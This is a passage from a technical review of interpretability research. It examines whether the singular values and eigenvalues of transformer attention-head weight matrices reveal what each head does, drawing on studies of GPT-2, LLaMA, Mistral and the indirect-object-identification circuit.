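"Flat" is a fair description of GPT-2, whose median head is close to random by this measure, but not of the other four models. In Mistral-7B, for example, the strongest direction holds about 4% of the median head's energy, while the noise edge for a head of that shape is about 1.2%.

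*SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) describes the weight spectra of similar models as heavy-tailed. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it reports a median stable rank of 27.7 out of 128, compared with a random baseline of 81, but capturing 99% of the energy took 106 directions. Like the earlier example head with three outliers, these heads look concentrated by stable rank but spread out by an energy count.

In the larger models, the weights account for some of the low rank, but most of the drop, from 66 components to 10 in Mistral-7B, appears only when the head processes text. Lee did not test untrained weights on real text or trained weights on shuffled text, so it is unclear how much of this drop depends on what the head has learned.

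A head reads residual vectors, which depend on the weights of earlier layers as well as on the words, so it is also imprecise to say that low rank comes from "the text". Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that attend a fixed distance back, such as previous-token heads, in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Such a head's queries all point in nearly the same direction before the model rotates them to encode position, and so do its keys. This happens because the residual vectors lie close to a cone and the head's weights project them onto the cone's axis. The pattern persisted on random prompts, so this low rank comes from how the head's weights align with the shape of the residual stream, whatever the text is about.

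### Weighting the matrix by its inputs

Since neither the weights nor the inputs are enough alone, a natural step is to combine them in one matrix and decompose that. Let M be the QK matrix, $\tilde M$ a low-rank approximation to it, and D their difference. The approximation changes the score between tokens t and s by $x_t^\top D\,x_s$, leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$. Any part of this change that is the same for every s cancels in the softmax, so one can subtract the average residual vector μ from $x_s$. If t and s are independent draws from the text, the average squared change is

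$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^\top D\,(x_s-\mu))^2\big] = \mathrm{tr}(S\,D\,\Sigma\,D^\top) = \big\lVert S^{1/2} D\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the residual vectors, $S = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$ is their covariance before subtracting the average, and the last expression is the sum of squared entries. The Eckart–Young theorem therefore applies to the data-weighted matrix

$$M_{\text{data}} = S^{1/2} M\,\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

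If we keep the weighted matrix's top k directions and then undo the two multiplications, we get the rank-k head whose scores have the smallest average squared error. A direction's energy now measures how much it contributes to differences between scores on this text. After we undo the weighting, the directions no longer have to be perpendicular, which may help them match the features a model uses.

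The average needs different treatment on the two sides. If all the *keys* have the same component along a direction, the softmax cancels its contribution. If all the *queries* do, the direction still raises the scores of some keys and lowers those of others, in the same way for every query. Suppose a toy head has M = diag(5, 1). Along the first coordinate, residual vectors have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and along the second they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result depends heavily on the weighting:

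| Weighting | First strength | Second strength | Energy in the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 96% |
| Σ on both sides | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2% |
| S on both sides | 45 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| S for queries, Σ for keys | 1.5 | 1 | 69% |

Zhang uses the version in the last row. The third row uses the weighting that Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive in *A3*, a method for compressing models. This weighting minimises the error in the raw scores, including the part that the softmax cancels.

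It takes less computation to get the squared singular values of $M_{\text{data}}$ as the eigenvalues of $S_q\Sigma_k$, where $S_q$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the corresponding $d_h$-by-$d_h$ matrices for the head's query and key vectors. Replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and adjusting $W_K$ to compensate can change the singular values of $W_Q$, but it turns this product into $A\,S_q\Sigma_k A^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. In a model such as GPT-2, computing $S_q$ from the actual queries also includes the query bias, which the QK matrix omits.

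Weighting by the data makes a large practical difference. Wong and colleagues compressed MPT-7B, a language model without rotary embeddings, by 20%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 78 with a weights-only method and 8 with their data-weighted one. For the larger MPT-30B, the perplexities were 13 and 6.7.

Zhang tested how well a 32-dimensional version of each LLaMA-3.1-8B head could find the 64 tokens the full head attends to most. The median share found was 37% with the top directions of the weights, 75% with the directions along which keys vary most, and 80% with the data-weighted directions. Most of the gain came from using the text at all, and including the query side added a smaller amount. Zhang also checked the assumption that the two tokens are independent. Across 1,024 heads, the predicted and actual reductions in squared score error had a correlation of 0.997.

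### SVD-Attention

Sanyal and colleagues use a simpler method. They keep the singular directions of the QK matrix as they are and change only their order, by giving each direction the score

$$I_i = \sigma_i\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x^\top u_i)\;\mathrm{Var}(x^\top v_i)} ,$$

where the variances are across the tokens of a calibration text. They then keep the smallest set of directions that holds a share 1 − ε of the total score.

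To find out whether the variances help, they compared this ranking with one based on singular values alone. On ViT-B, an image classifier, the data-aware ranking was more accurate by 0.1 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 0.7 points at ε = 0.3. Its advantage was far larger on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned to answer questions about news articles. After they truncated four middle layers, the data-aware ranking scored 60 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers. Singular values alone scored 21, even though that method kept about ten more directions per head.

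They also compared layers that their method flags as redundant with the same number of layers elsewhere in the model:

| Model and test | Intact | Flagged layers truncated | Other layers truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, questions about Wikipedia (F1) | 83.0 | 82.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.47 | 5.58 | 8.11 |

The flagged layers were in the early to middle part of the model for sentiment analysis, image classification and text generation, but late in the model for question answering and for labelling every pixel of an image. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the last two tasks need token-level detail deeper into the model.

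It isn't clear that the score alone picked these layers. In ViT-B the flagged layers are 6 to 8, counting from zero, and truncating them saved 0.76% of the model's computation. Truncating layers 0 to 2 saved 2.47%. All of ViT-B's layers are the same size, so, going by the score, about three times as much could be discarded from layers 0 to 2, which were not flagged. Accuracy did fall slightly less when the flagged layers were truncated, from 81.1% to 77.9%, compared with 77.2% for layers 0 to 2. If accuracy after truncation influenced the choice of layers, it is less impressive that accuracy held up well when the chosen layers were truncated.

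The score also gives no weight to a direction along which the queries are constant, even if the keys vary. This is the error in the second row of the toy example. With rotary embeddings, the score can also fail on the key side by discarding a bias towards certain distances. Sanyal and colleagues regard this as a minor loss because the bias carries no information about the tokens, but attending at a certain distance is the function of the heads that Cheng and colleagues studied.

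The calibration text determines the order of the directions, but the researcher still has to choose an arbitrary cutoff. In RoBERTa's flagged layers, ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kept an average of 49, 38 and 29 directions out of 64, with F1 scores of 83.2, 83.1 and 82.9. A researcher could report any of these averages as the rank that the heads use.

### Attention sinks

A direction can dominate on real text without being related to a task. For example, attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of this unneeded attention on a single token, usually the first. Researchers call that token an attention sink.

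An attention sink makes the attention scores look low-rank. If every query gives the first token the same high score, those scores form a column of equal numbers, which needs only one component. In one LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee plots, the average score after centring was 6.1 for the first token and 1.5 for a token attending to itself. Sinks are therefore a likely reason that one component holds 72% of the score energy in GPT-2's median head.

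Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced much of that model's sink to the query bias. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In the middle and later layers, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token an average of 56% of their attention. Setting the query bias to zero cut this to 25%. Replacing the first token's position vector with the second token's cut it to 2%, while erasing the first token's content made almost no difference. The sink therefore depends on the first token's position, not its content, and comes partly from the query bias, which is outside the QK matrix. If Lee recorded GPT-2's queries with their bias, as the model computes them, the bias accounts for some of the gap between 49 components and 2.

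Sinks also show up in the outputs of attention layers. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), Kim and colleagues ran a one-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16 passages of 512 tokens. For each layer, they computed the similarity between the attention outputs at every pair of positions and took the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. They then measured how much of its squared length lay in the space spanned by the attention columns of at most eight sink tokens. A random direction would have less than 2% of its squared length there. The leading eigenvector's share was often far higher, and removing the sink columns moved the largest eigenvalue towards the noise edge in most layers.

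Kim and colleagues tested a model with an extra gate that weakens sinks, although they took these measurements before the gate acts. They analysed whole layers rather than single heads, and patterns over token positions rather than directions in the residual stream, so their result doesn't identify any singular direction of an OV matrix as a sink. But it does show that an outlier can be real, far above the noise edge and dominant on ordinary text while reflecting only where a head puts attention that has no other use. Before naming a head after its strongest data-weighted direction, a researcher should check whether that direction mainly separates the first token from the rest. A simple test would be to leave the first token out of the covariances and repeat the decomposition.

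### Which text?

A QK matrix has one spectrum, but the spectrum of a data-weighted matrix changes with each text. Lee found that the number of components needed to reach 90% varied by only about one between the five books, but two texts can need the same number of directions without sharing any of them. Lee argues that the useful directions change with every context, so no fixed projection could capture them.

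The evidence is mixed. *ShadowKV* (2024) reports that the keys of different texts do not strongly share a low-dimensional subspace, while those of a text and its continuation do. *KV-COBRA* (2026) reports that one fixed set of directions per head captures the structure of the keys well if it is chosen before the rotary embedding is applied. The embedding rotates the keys differently at each position, and the average over positions then has much less structure. Lee measured scores after rotation, which may have made the directions look more dependent on context than they are. Wong and colleagues' fixed projections also worked on text from sources other than the one used for calibration.

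The choice of text seems to matter little for average performance. Sanyal and colleagues varied the calibration set for RoBERTa from 100 to 19,548 examples, and the F1 score after truncating the flagged layers changed by only 0.25. The flagged layers also remained the safest to truncate when the researchers calibrated on questions about Wikipedia and tested on news. Zhang's data-weighted directions outperformed the directions of greatest key variance in all nine pairings of literature, non-fiction and code.

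Zhang's other results show that good average performance can hide a serious error. With 512 calibration tokens, the compressed heads kept the sink token among their top choices in 87–99% of cases. With longer calibration texts, this fell to 34–47%, probably because one unusual token counts for less in a longer average. On 32,000-token texts, the model's perplexity rose from 14 to 64 when the calibration text grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, even though the extra data made the covariances more accurate. Zhang prevented this by forcing the heads to keep the first four tokens.

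A rare job can disappear in the same way. Suppose a direction links two features, each with a component of 1 in one token in a thousand and 0 in the rest. Weighting cuts this direction's singular value by a factor of 1,000, and its energy by a factor of a million, relative to an equally strong direction along which every token varies by about 1. Any energy rule would discard the rare direction. The independence assumption makes this worse, because related rare features tend to occur in the same passage, as two mentions of one name do. Zhang's correlation of 0.997 doesn't rule this out, because common tokens dominate an average over all pairs.

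For a head that moves names in the indirect-object task, the name direction could rank low in a spectrum computed on Darwin's writing but near the top in one computed on prompts about Mary and John. But to choose those prompts, the researcher must already suspect what the head does. It is safer to compute the spectrum on both kinds of text and state which text supports each claim about the head.

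## Can the shape of a spectrum identify a head's role?

Two attention heads can have identical singular values and do different jobs. Take a matrix $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ and rotate its inputs by $R_2$ and its outputs by $R_1$:

$$R_1 M R_2 = (R_1U)\,\Sigma\,(R_2^\top V)^\top .$$

The new matrix reads from and writes to different directions but has the same Σ. Any energy rule, noise edge, gap rule or effective rank that uses only the singular values therefore gives the same result for both matrices, so none of them can identify a head's role.

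### Copying and permuting with one spectrum

Suppose a vocabulary contains only Mary, John and Anna, each with its own perpendicular direction. Here are two possible OV matrices:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A head with matrix C copies, because it raises the score of whichever name it attends to. A head with matrix P raises John's score when it attends to Mary, Anna's when it attends to John, and Mary's when it attends to Anna. A head with matrix −C lowers the score of the name it attends to. All three matrices have singular values of 3, 2 and 1. GPT-2 small has both name movers, which copy names, and "negative name movers" such as L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), which suppress copying.

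Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested how much the directions matter in real QK matrices. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Li kept the singular values but drew random directions. Li compared the real and randomised matrices by how much of each matrix is antisymmetric (changes sign when the query and key tokens swap places) and how much of its eigenvalues is imaginary. On at least one measure, 141 heads were more than two standard deviations from their randomised versions. The singular values were the same in both, so they can't account for the difference.

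### Heads that act like the identity

A head can also have a simple job but no strong directions. An ideal copying head has 64 equal singular values. An ideal duplicate-token head would have a similar QK matrix, because it has to match every word with itself. For a flat spectrum like this, a top-five rule keeps 8% of the energy and a 90% rule keeps 58 directions. A noise edge keeps none, so a researcher who used it would conclude that the head had learned nothing.

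That conclusion would be wrong even judging by the spectrum alone, which is much flatter than an untrained head's. A test for spectra flatter than noise, as well as for outliers, would easily detect an ideal copying head.

L4H7 in GPT-2 small may be a real example. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed it while comparing the subspaces that heads read and write. Many earlier heads write to the directions that L4H7 reads through its value weights, and many later heads read the directions it writes. The researchers then found that L4H7 is an "identity head", meaning that nearly every token attends to itself. They suggest it passes what earlier heads have written on to later heads. That role is easy to describe but probably needs many directions.

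The attention pattern alone doesn't prove that L4H7 has a flat spectrum. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token, so a head could attend to the current token by matching position vectors, which might take only a few directions. The pattern also doesn't show what the OV matrix does, since a head that reads its own token could alter what it reads before writing it back. If L4H7 relays a whole subspace unchanged, its OV matrix should have nearly equal singular values and nearly equal, positive nonzero eigenvalues. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries information forward anyway, which makes it hard to isolate what L4H7 contributes.

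### Why eigenvalues can detect copying

An eigenvector of M is an input that M only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$. Eigenvalues therefore describe how an output compares with its input, while singular values don't, because their input and output directions can be completely different.

The eigenvalues of C are 3, 2 and 1. Those of P are the three solutions of $\lambda^3 = 6$, which are 1.82 and −0.91 ± 1.57i. A common summary is the copying score

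$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 for C, 0 for P and −1 for −C. The numerator equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is the total effect that tokens have on their own scores. In P that total is zero because no name raises or lowers its own score.

For a real head, the input and output must be in the same units, so researchers apply the score to the token-to-token matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ converts tokens into vectors and $W_U$ converts vectors into logits. This matrix has tens of thousands of rows, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only $d_h$ by $d_h$.

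A high score doesn't guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-token matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 gets a perfect copying score of 1, but it can still make the first token lower its own logit by 1 and raise the second token's by 3. Elhage and colleagues warned about such exceptions when they used eigenvalues to identify copying heads.

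A score near zero is even less informative. A permutation scores zero, a random matrix scores roughly zero, and a head that maps countries to their capitals would probably score near zero too. The score also assumes that the head reads raw token embeddings, but heads in later layers read vectors that earlier layers have changed. The score can help find copying heads, but it can't sort the rest into roles.

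### Eigenvalues in a minimal IOI model

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applied the same score to a model small enough to understand almost completely. The task was a simplified version of IOI with six possible names. Each prompt listed two names, repeated one of them and ended with a marker token, and the model had to output the name that appeared only once. The model trained on all 60 possible prompts. A one-layer model with two heads reached 100% accuracy, while a one-head model couldn't tell the two names apart.

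The first of the two heads attends to both names in the opening pair and writes roughly their sum. The second writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name.

The OV eigenvalues fit this account. Adhikari describes the first head's eigenvalues as those of a copying head. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts, which Adhikari interprets as copying combined with subtraction. But Adhikari had already worked out the heads' roles from their attention patterns and outputs. Someone who saw only the second head's eigenvalues would have trouble guessing that the head computes a difference between two names.

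The QK eigenvalues are weaker evidence. The second head has a large negative eigenvalue, about −17.5, and a score of −0.65, compared with −0.06 for the first head. Adhikari takes this as a sign of strong suppression. However, each head has only four nonzero eigenvalues, and by a rough calculation the scores of random 4-by-4 matrices have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so −0.65 isn't very unusual. The eigenvalues also depend on how all eight tokens in the vocabulary would attend to one another, but only how the marker token attends affects the answer, because the model has one layer and gives its answer at the marker.

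### What QK eigenvalues can and can't reveal

Some features of QK eigenvalues follow from algebra, whatever the head's role. The symmetric part of a QK matrix, $(M + M^\top)/2$, determines how strongly a vector attends to itself. Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of this part were negative in one GPT-2 head, and proposed that they caused the head's self-suppressing behaviour. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every head.

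M maps a subspace of at least $d - d_h$ dimensions to zero, so $x^\top M x = 0$ for every x in that subspace. If the symmetric part had more than $d_h$ positive eigenvalues, the span of their eigenvectors would share some nonzero x with this subspace, and $x^\top M x$ would have to be both positive and zero. The same argument limits the negative eigenvalues to $d_h$. Unless the query and key weights overlap in an unusual way, the symmetric part has rank $2d_h$, so it must have exactly $d_h$ eigenvalues of each sign. The number of negative eigenvalues therefore gives no information about a head's role, although training does affect their sizes.

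Other features do vary with role. In GPT-2 small, Li found that stronger previous-token heads had more antisymmetric QK matrices (a rank correlation of 0.47), while stronger duplicate-token and induction heads had more symmetric ones (−0.59 and −0.50). Li had predicted the opposite for induction heads. None of the QK measures correlated significantly with how strongly a head copied, which is expected if copying depends on the OV matrix.

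However, heads with the same role can have differently shaped spectra in different models. Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models and ranked them against the other heads in the same model by how imaginary their eigenvalues were. The median previous-token head was between the 14th and 26th percentiles in the four models without rotary embeddings, and between the 79th and 89th in the three with them. Li's explanation is that a head can find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors if the residual stream contains them, but has to use rotations in a rotary model.

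Li also trained small two-layer models with a penalty that made their QK matrices almost perfectly symmetric. The models still developed strong previous-token and induction heads, but the models with learned position vectors took an average of 1,740 training steps to do so, instead of 600. The spectrum that usually accompanies a role may therefore be the easiest one to learn, rather than one the role requires.

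### Sorting heads by the shape of their singular values

Darveshi proposes a taxonomy of heads based only on the singular values of their QK matrices. Darveshi divides each head's squared singular values by their average, makes a histogram, and sorts the histograms into six clusters. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter α and a scale parameter closely fits each cluster's average histogram. Darveshi suggests checking next whether clusters with low α contain heads that affect the output directly and those with high α contain heads that gather information, or the reverse. Without that check, the clusters only group heads with similar spectra and don't identify their roles.

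The clustering method also returns six groups whether or not six kinds of head exist, and Darveshi chose the number to make the plots clearer. The shape parameter adds little to the measures of effective rank, either. If one fits the gamma curve by matching the mean and variance, then

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{d_h}{1 + 1/\alpha}.$$

An untrained head would have an α of 6 in GPT-2 small and 16 in LLaMA-3-8B. A cluster with low α therefore contains heads with concentrated energy. The rotation argument applies to α as it does to any other summary of the singular values.

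The gamma curve may not be special. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* fitted gamma, lognormal and Weibull distributions to the sizes of eigenvalues in its 14 models and found that all three did about equally well. This isn't an exact replication, because Darveshi used squared singular values.

Darveshi also compared layers and found that the spectra in layers 33 to 48 of Llama 3.1 405B have unusually thin tails. Darveshi suggests that these layers may not be fully trained, or that they may do different jobs in different contexts. Deciding between these explanations would require observing the heads as the model runs.

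### Weight decay lowers rank too

A head can have few strong directions because of how its model was trained. Weight decay is the clearest case. Write $\lVert W\rVert^2$ for the energy of a matrix and λ for the strength of the decay. In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert^2\big) \;\ge\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i ,$$

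where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the QK matrix. The two sides are equal when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ split every singular value evenly. The sum on the right is the nuclear norm. A penalty on it pulls every singular value down with the same force, however small the value already is, so weak directions can reach exactly zero. A penalty on the squares would pull less and less as a value shrank.

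Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that the two penalties lead to the same solutions. Let G be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to the QK matrix. At any minimum of the penalised loss,

$$W_K G^\top = -\lambda W_Q, \qquad W_Q G = -\lambda W_K .$$

If we multiply the first equation on the right by $W_Q^\top$ and the second by $W_K^\top$, the left sides become transposes of each other, so $W_Q W_Q^\top = W_K W_K^\top$, which is the even split. The same holds for the value and output weights. In an idealised model of training with very small steps, the difference between the two penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training ends.

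Llama-2-7B seems to have come close to this balance, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that the two sides of the inequality were almost equal for nearly all its heads. The spectrum of $W_Q$ alone may therefore be less arbitrary in practice than in principle.

In their simplest example, a product of two matrices has to learn a target with singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, from inputs with no preferred direction. With weight decay λ = 0.4, training subtracts 0.4 from each value and stops at zero, which leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the learned rank is three. A single matrix trained on the same target with the same decay would divide every value by 1.4 and keep a rank of five.

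Kobayashi and colleagues then trained language models with 125 million parameters, changing the weight decay only in the attention layers. Stronger decay greatly reduced the rank of both the QK and OV matrices. With the feed-forward decay fixed at 0.1, however, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.25 had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text, and perplexity stayed between 11.67 and 11.72. The heads may still have changed roles in ways that don't affect perplexity.

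In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect in larger models. With the usual decay of 0.1, the attention matrices of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model stayed close to full rank. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrices but left the OV matrices close to full rank. The same decay setting can have different effects in different training runs, partly because the optimiser multiplies it by the learning rate at every step.

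A head described as "close to full rank" can still have strong directions. Kobayashi and colleagues measure rank by counting how many singular values it takes to reach 95% of their sum. By that measure, the earlier example head with three outliers has a rank of 61 out of 64.

The amount of training data also affects the spectrum. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, calculated the spectrum that a single head should learn when another attention matrix, the target, generates its training data. Apart from an overall scale, the head learns the target plus random noise, with a constant ε subtracted from every eigenvalue and any negative results set to zero. More data reduces the noise, and stronger weight decay raises ε.

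Suppose the target's only nonzero eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 1. If the noise bulk extends to 3, only two outliers are visible, at 3.75 and 3.13. With more data, the bulk might extend only to 1, and all three outliers would be visible, at 3.08, 2.13 and 1.25. Subtracting an ε of 1.3 would then remove the bulk and the weakest outlier, leaving a matrix of rank two. So a researcher could count two strong directions in one head and three in another when both were learning the same job.

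The theory supports treating outliers as learned features, because each one corresponds to a direction in the target when the head has learned it well. But it assumes random Gaussian inputs and identical query and key weights, so it doesn't cover, for example, previous-token heads, whose attention depends on token order.

Weight decay is a bigger problem for comparisons between models than for comparisons within one. All the heads in a model usually train with the same decay, so decay can't explain by itself why one head has a lower rank than another. But in the simple example, a direction survived only if learning it reduced the loss by more than the penalty. A low rank may therefore mean that few of the head's directions met that condition, whatever those directions do.

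## What happens to known head roles when the cutoff changes?

The fairest way to test a cutoff is on heads whose roles are already known from other evidence, such as the IOI heads of GPT-2 small. If a cutoff discards the directions a head uses to perform its role, it is wrong for that head, however well it separates signal from noise. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies a cutoff on the singular values of a fixed set of these heads and records how each head's description changes. But several studies have searched these heads for the directions that matter without selecting them by size, so we can check which of those directions a size-based cutoff would have kept.

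### Reading singular vectors as tokens

Beren Millidge and Sid Black made an early attempt in their 2022 post *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. They converted singular vectors into scores over the vocabulary and looked for a theme among the highest-scoring tokens, using a language model to help interpret the lists. They found themes in OV matrices and feed-forward weights, but not in QK matrices.

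This method has no built-in cutoff. Every vector has some highest-scoring tokens, even one of pure noise, so the researcher has to decide where the themes stop being real. Elhelo and Geva object that the lists don't connect a head's inputs to its outputs. In the earlier example with three names, one OV matrix copied each name and another replaced it with a different name. Both matrices have the output directions Mary, John and Anna, so a researcher who read only those would give the two heads the same role at any cutoff.

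### One direction out of 64

Merullo and colleagues connected inputs to outputs by asking which direction of an earlier head a later head reads. They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced. If W is the earlier head's OV matrix and R is the later head's matrix, arranged so that it acts on what W writes, the score is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert R\,W\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert},$$

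where the double bars stand for the square root of a matrix's energy. On whole heads the score was too noisy to use. Pairs of heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues therefore split W into its 64 pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ and scored each one separately. For a single piece the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CS}_i = \frac{\lVert R\,u_i\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert}.$$

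The singular value $\sigma_i$ cancels out, so a direction scores highly if the later head reads it strongly, no matter how strongly the earlier head writes to it. In GPT-2 small, a random direction would score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

The inhibition heads keep a name mover from copying the repeated name. In the inhibition head L8H6, the third-strongest direction scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with the name mover L9H9. The largest of 64 random values would usually be two to three standard deviations above average. The corresponding direction was the second-strongest in L8H10 and the seventh-strongest in L7H9. The duplicate-token head L3H0 communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through its second- and third-strongest directions. None of these directions is the strongest in its head.

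Merullo and colleagues then measured how much more L9H9 attends to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. This difference is normally about 0.7. It fell to 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring direction in each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the direction with the largest singular value. A researcher who described these heads by the direction with the largest singular value would therefore miss almost all of the inhibition, and one who used the highest-scoring direction would still miss more than half. They did not report results for two, five or ten directions per head, which would show how quickly the role returns as directions are added.

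Removing the highest-scoring direction from one head at a time usually lowered the difference by only 7–14%, and removing it from L7H3 had little effect. The inhibition heads partly back each other up, so ablating one direction in one head can make that direction look less important than it is.

Merullo and colleagues also replaced the output of L8H10 with a vector along its second direction, varying the vector's length and sign. One sign made L9H9 avoid whichever name came first in the sentence, and the other made it avoid the second name. The direction therefore encodes a position rather than a particular name or the fact that a name was repeated. In another experiment, they copied only the activity along the inhibition directions from one prompt into a nearly identical prompt with the opposite answer. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original answer, but the model switched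 to the other name only 35% of the time.

How many directions the role needs also depends on the task. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that list several objects, repeat all but one of them and ask for the missing one. Varying one direction in one head could steer L9H9 only to the first or last object. Varying three directions, one from each of three inhibition heads, could also steer it to objects in the middle. By choosing the setting that matched the right answer, they raised the model's accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. With about nine or ten objects, the regions of settings that steered the head to each position began to break up. Studying only sentences with two names would have given no reason to look for more than one dimension.

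A high composition score doesn't establish a head's role. L8H3's strongest direction had the highest score with L9H9 of any direction in any earlier head, yet removing it changed the inhibition measure by less than 0.01. Adding it to the residual stream raised L9H9's attention to the relevant word inconsistently, and only from 9% to 12% on average. L8H3 seems to attend to plausible continuations, such as "pork" much more than a drink after "eating".

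Induction heads are well known to rely on previous-token heads for information about which token came before each position. But when Merullo and colleagues scored the directions of the previous-token head L4H11 against the keys of the induction head L5H5, no direction stood out. This would be expected if L4H11 passes on the identity of the previous token, because distinguishing thousands of tokens probably takes many directions.

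### Choosing directions by what they contribute

The composition score uses only the weights, but Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, choose directions separately for every pair of tokens. They measure how much each of the head's 64 QK directions adds to the attention score, treat the largest set of contributions that sums to zero or less as noise, and keep the rest. If a head had only six directions, contributing 12, 5, 3, 1, −2 and −4, the rule would keep the first two, because the last four sum to −2 and including the 5 would make the sum positive.

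This rule doesn't require choosing a percentage, but its result depends on the negative contributions. If they were −1 and −2 instead, the rule would also keep the direction that contributed 3, even though no positive contribution had changed. Franco and Crovella suspect the rule is too permissive. They also found that strong negative contributions, all of which the rule discards, help determine when a head does not attend.

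On 256 IOI prompts, in cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token other than the first, the rule usually kept 20 directions or fewer, and often two or three. These small numbers are weaker evidence of specialisation than they appear. By a rough calculation, if the 64 contributions were random, the rule would keep about four directions when their total was one standard deviation above zero, and eight or nine when it was two above. Each head's repeated use of the same directions across prompts is stronger evidence, although the prompts came from only 15 templates.

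The number of directions each head used fits its task. L4H11 mainly used one direction to find the previous token. The inhibition head L8H6 used about six, and the name mover L9H9 used a larger set, of which 12 appeared in at least 100 cases. L3H0 used a broad range, which makes sense for a head that checks whether two tokens are identical.

Together with the results from Merullo and colleagues, this means that a head can use few directions in one matrix and many in the other. L3H0 compares tokens along many directions but passes the match to later heads through only two. L4H11 seems to find its target with one direction and pass on what it reads through many. Calling either head "low-rank" would therefore be accurate for only one of its two matrices.

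Which directions matter also depends on the input. When these heads were not attending to any one token, a completely different set of directions, also small and consistent, accounted for their scores. A single list of retained directions would therefore have to include both those that make a head attend and those that stop it.

Keeping every direction didn't work either. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions to trace which earlier heads contribute to the name movers L9H9 and L10H0, many heads appeared to contribute and the known relationships did not stand out. With only the selected directions, L8H6 was prominent for both name movers, and L7H3 and L7H9 also appeared for L9H9. They confirmed many of these links by editing the selected part of an earlier head's output. Removing it usually made the model worse at IOI, and strengthening it made the model better. These edits typically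 changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%.

Their final map of the circuit depends on further cutoffs. For each token, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70% of the total contribution, and they drew a link only if it appeared at least 65 times in the 256 prompts. Keeping only links that appeared more than 170 times left 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known IOI heads that the trace could have reached.

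### Learning which directions to keep

*Beyond Components* uses training to choose which singular directions to keep. It gives every singular direction in GPT-2 small a mask between 0 and 1 that scales the direction's strength. It then adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while penalising the masks' sum. A direction counts as kept if its mask ends above 0.01. On IOI, this kept about 9% of the directions, and the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

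The penalty weight acts as the cutoff here, because a heavier penalty removes more directions. *Beyond Components* used the same weight for all its tasks. It reports that the learned selection reproduces the model's behaviour much better than the same approach does when it keeps the directions with the largest singular values. That is good evidence against top-k rules for a particular task, though a method trained on the task ought to beat one that wasn't.

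The clearest example of a role that depends on the cutoff is the name mover L9H6. *Beyond Components* describes three directions of its QK matrix:

| Direction | Mask | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.53 | The first token of the text |
| 7th | 0.64 | Names, as opposed to actions such as "went" and "gave" |
| 28th | 0.97 | Names, often more strongly at their first mention |

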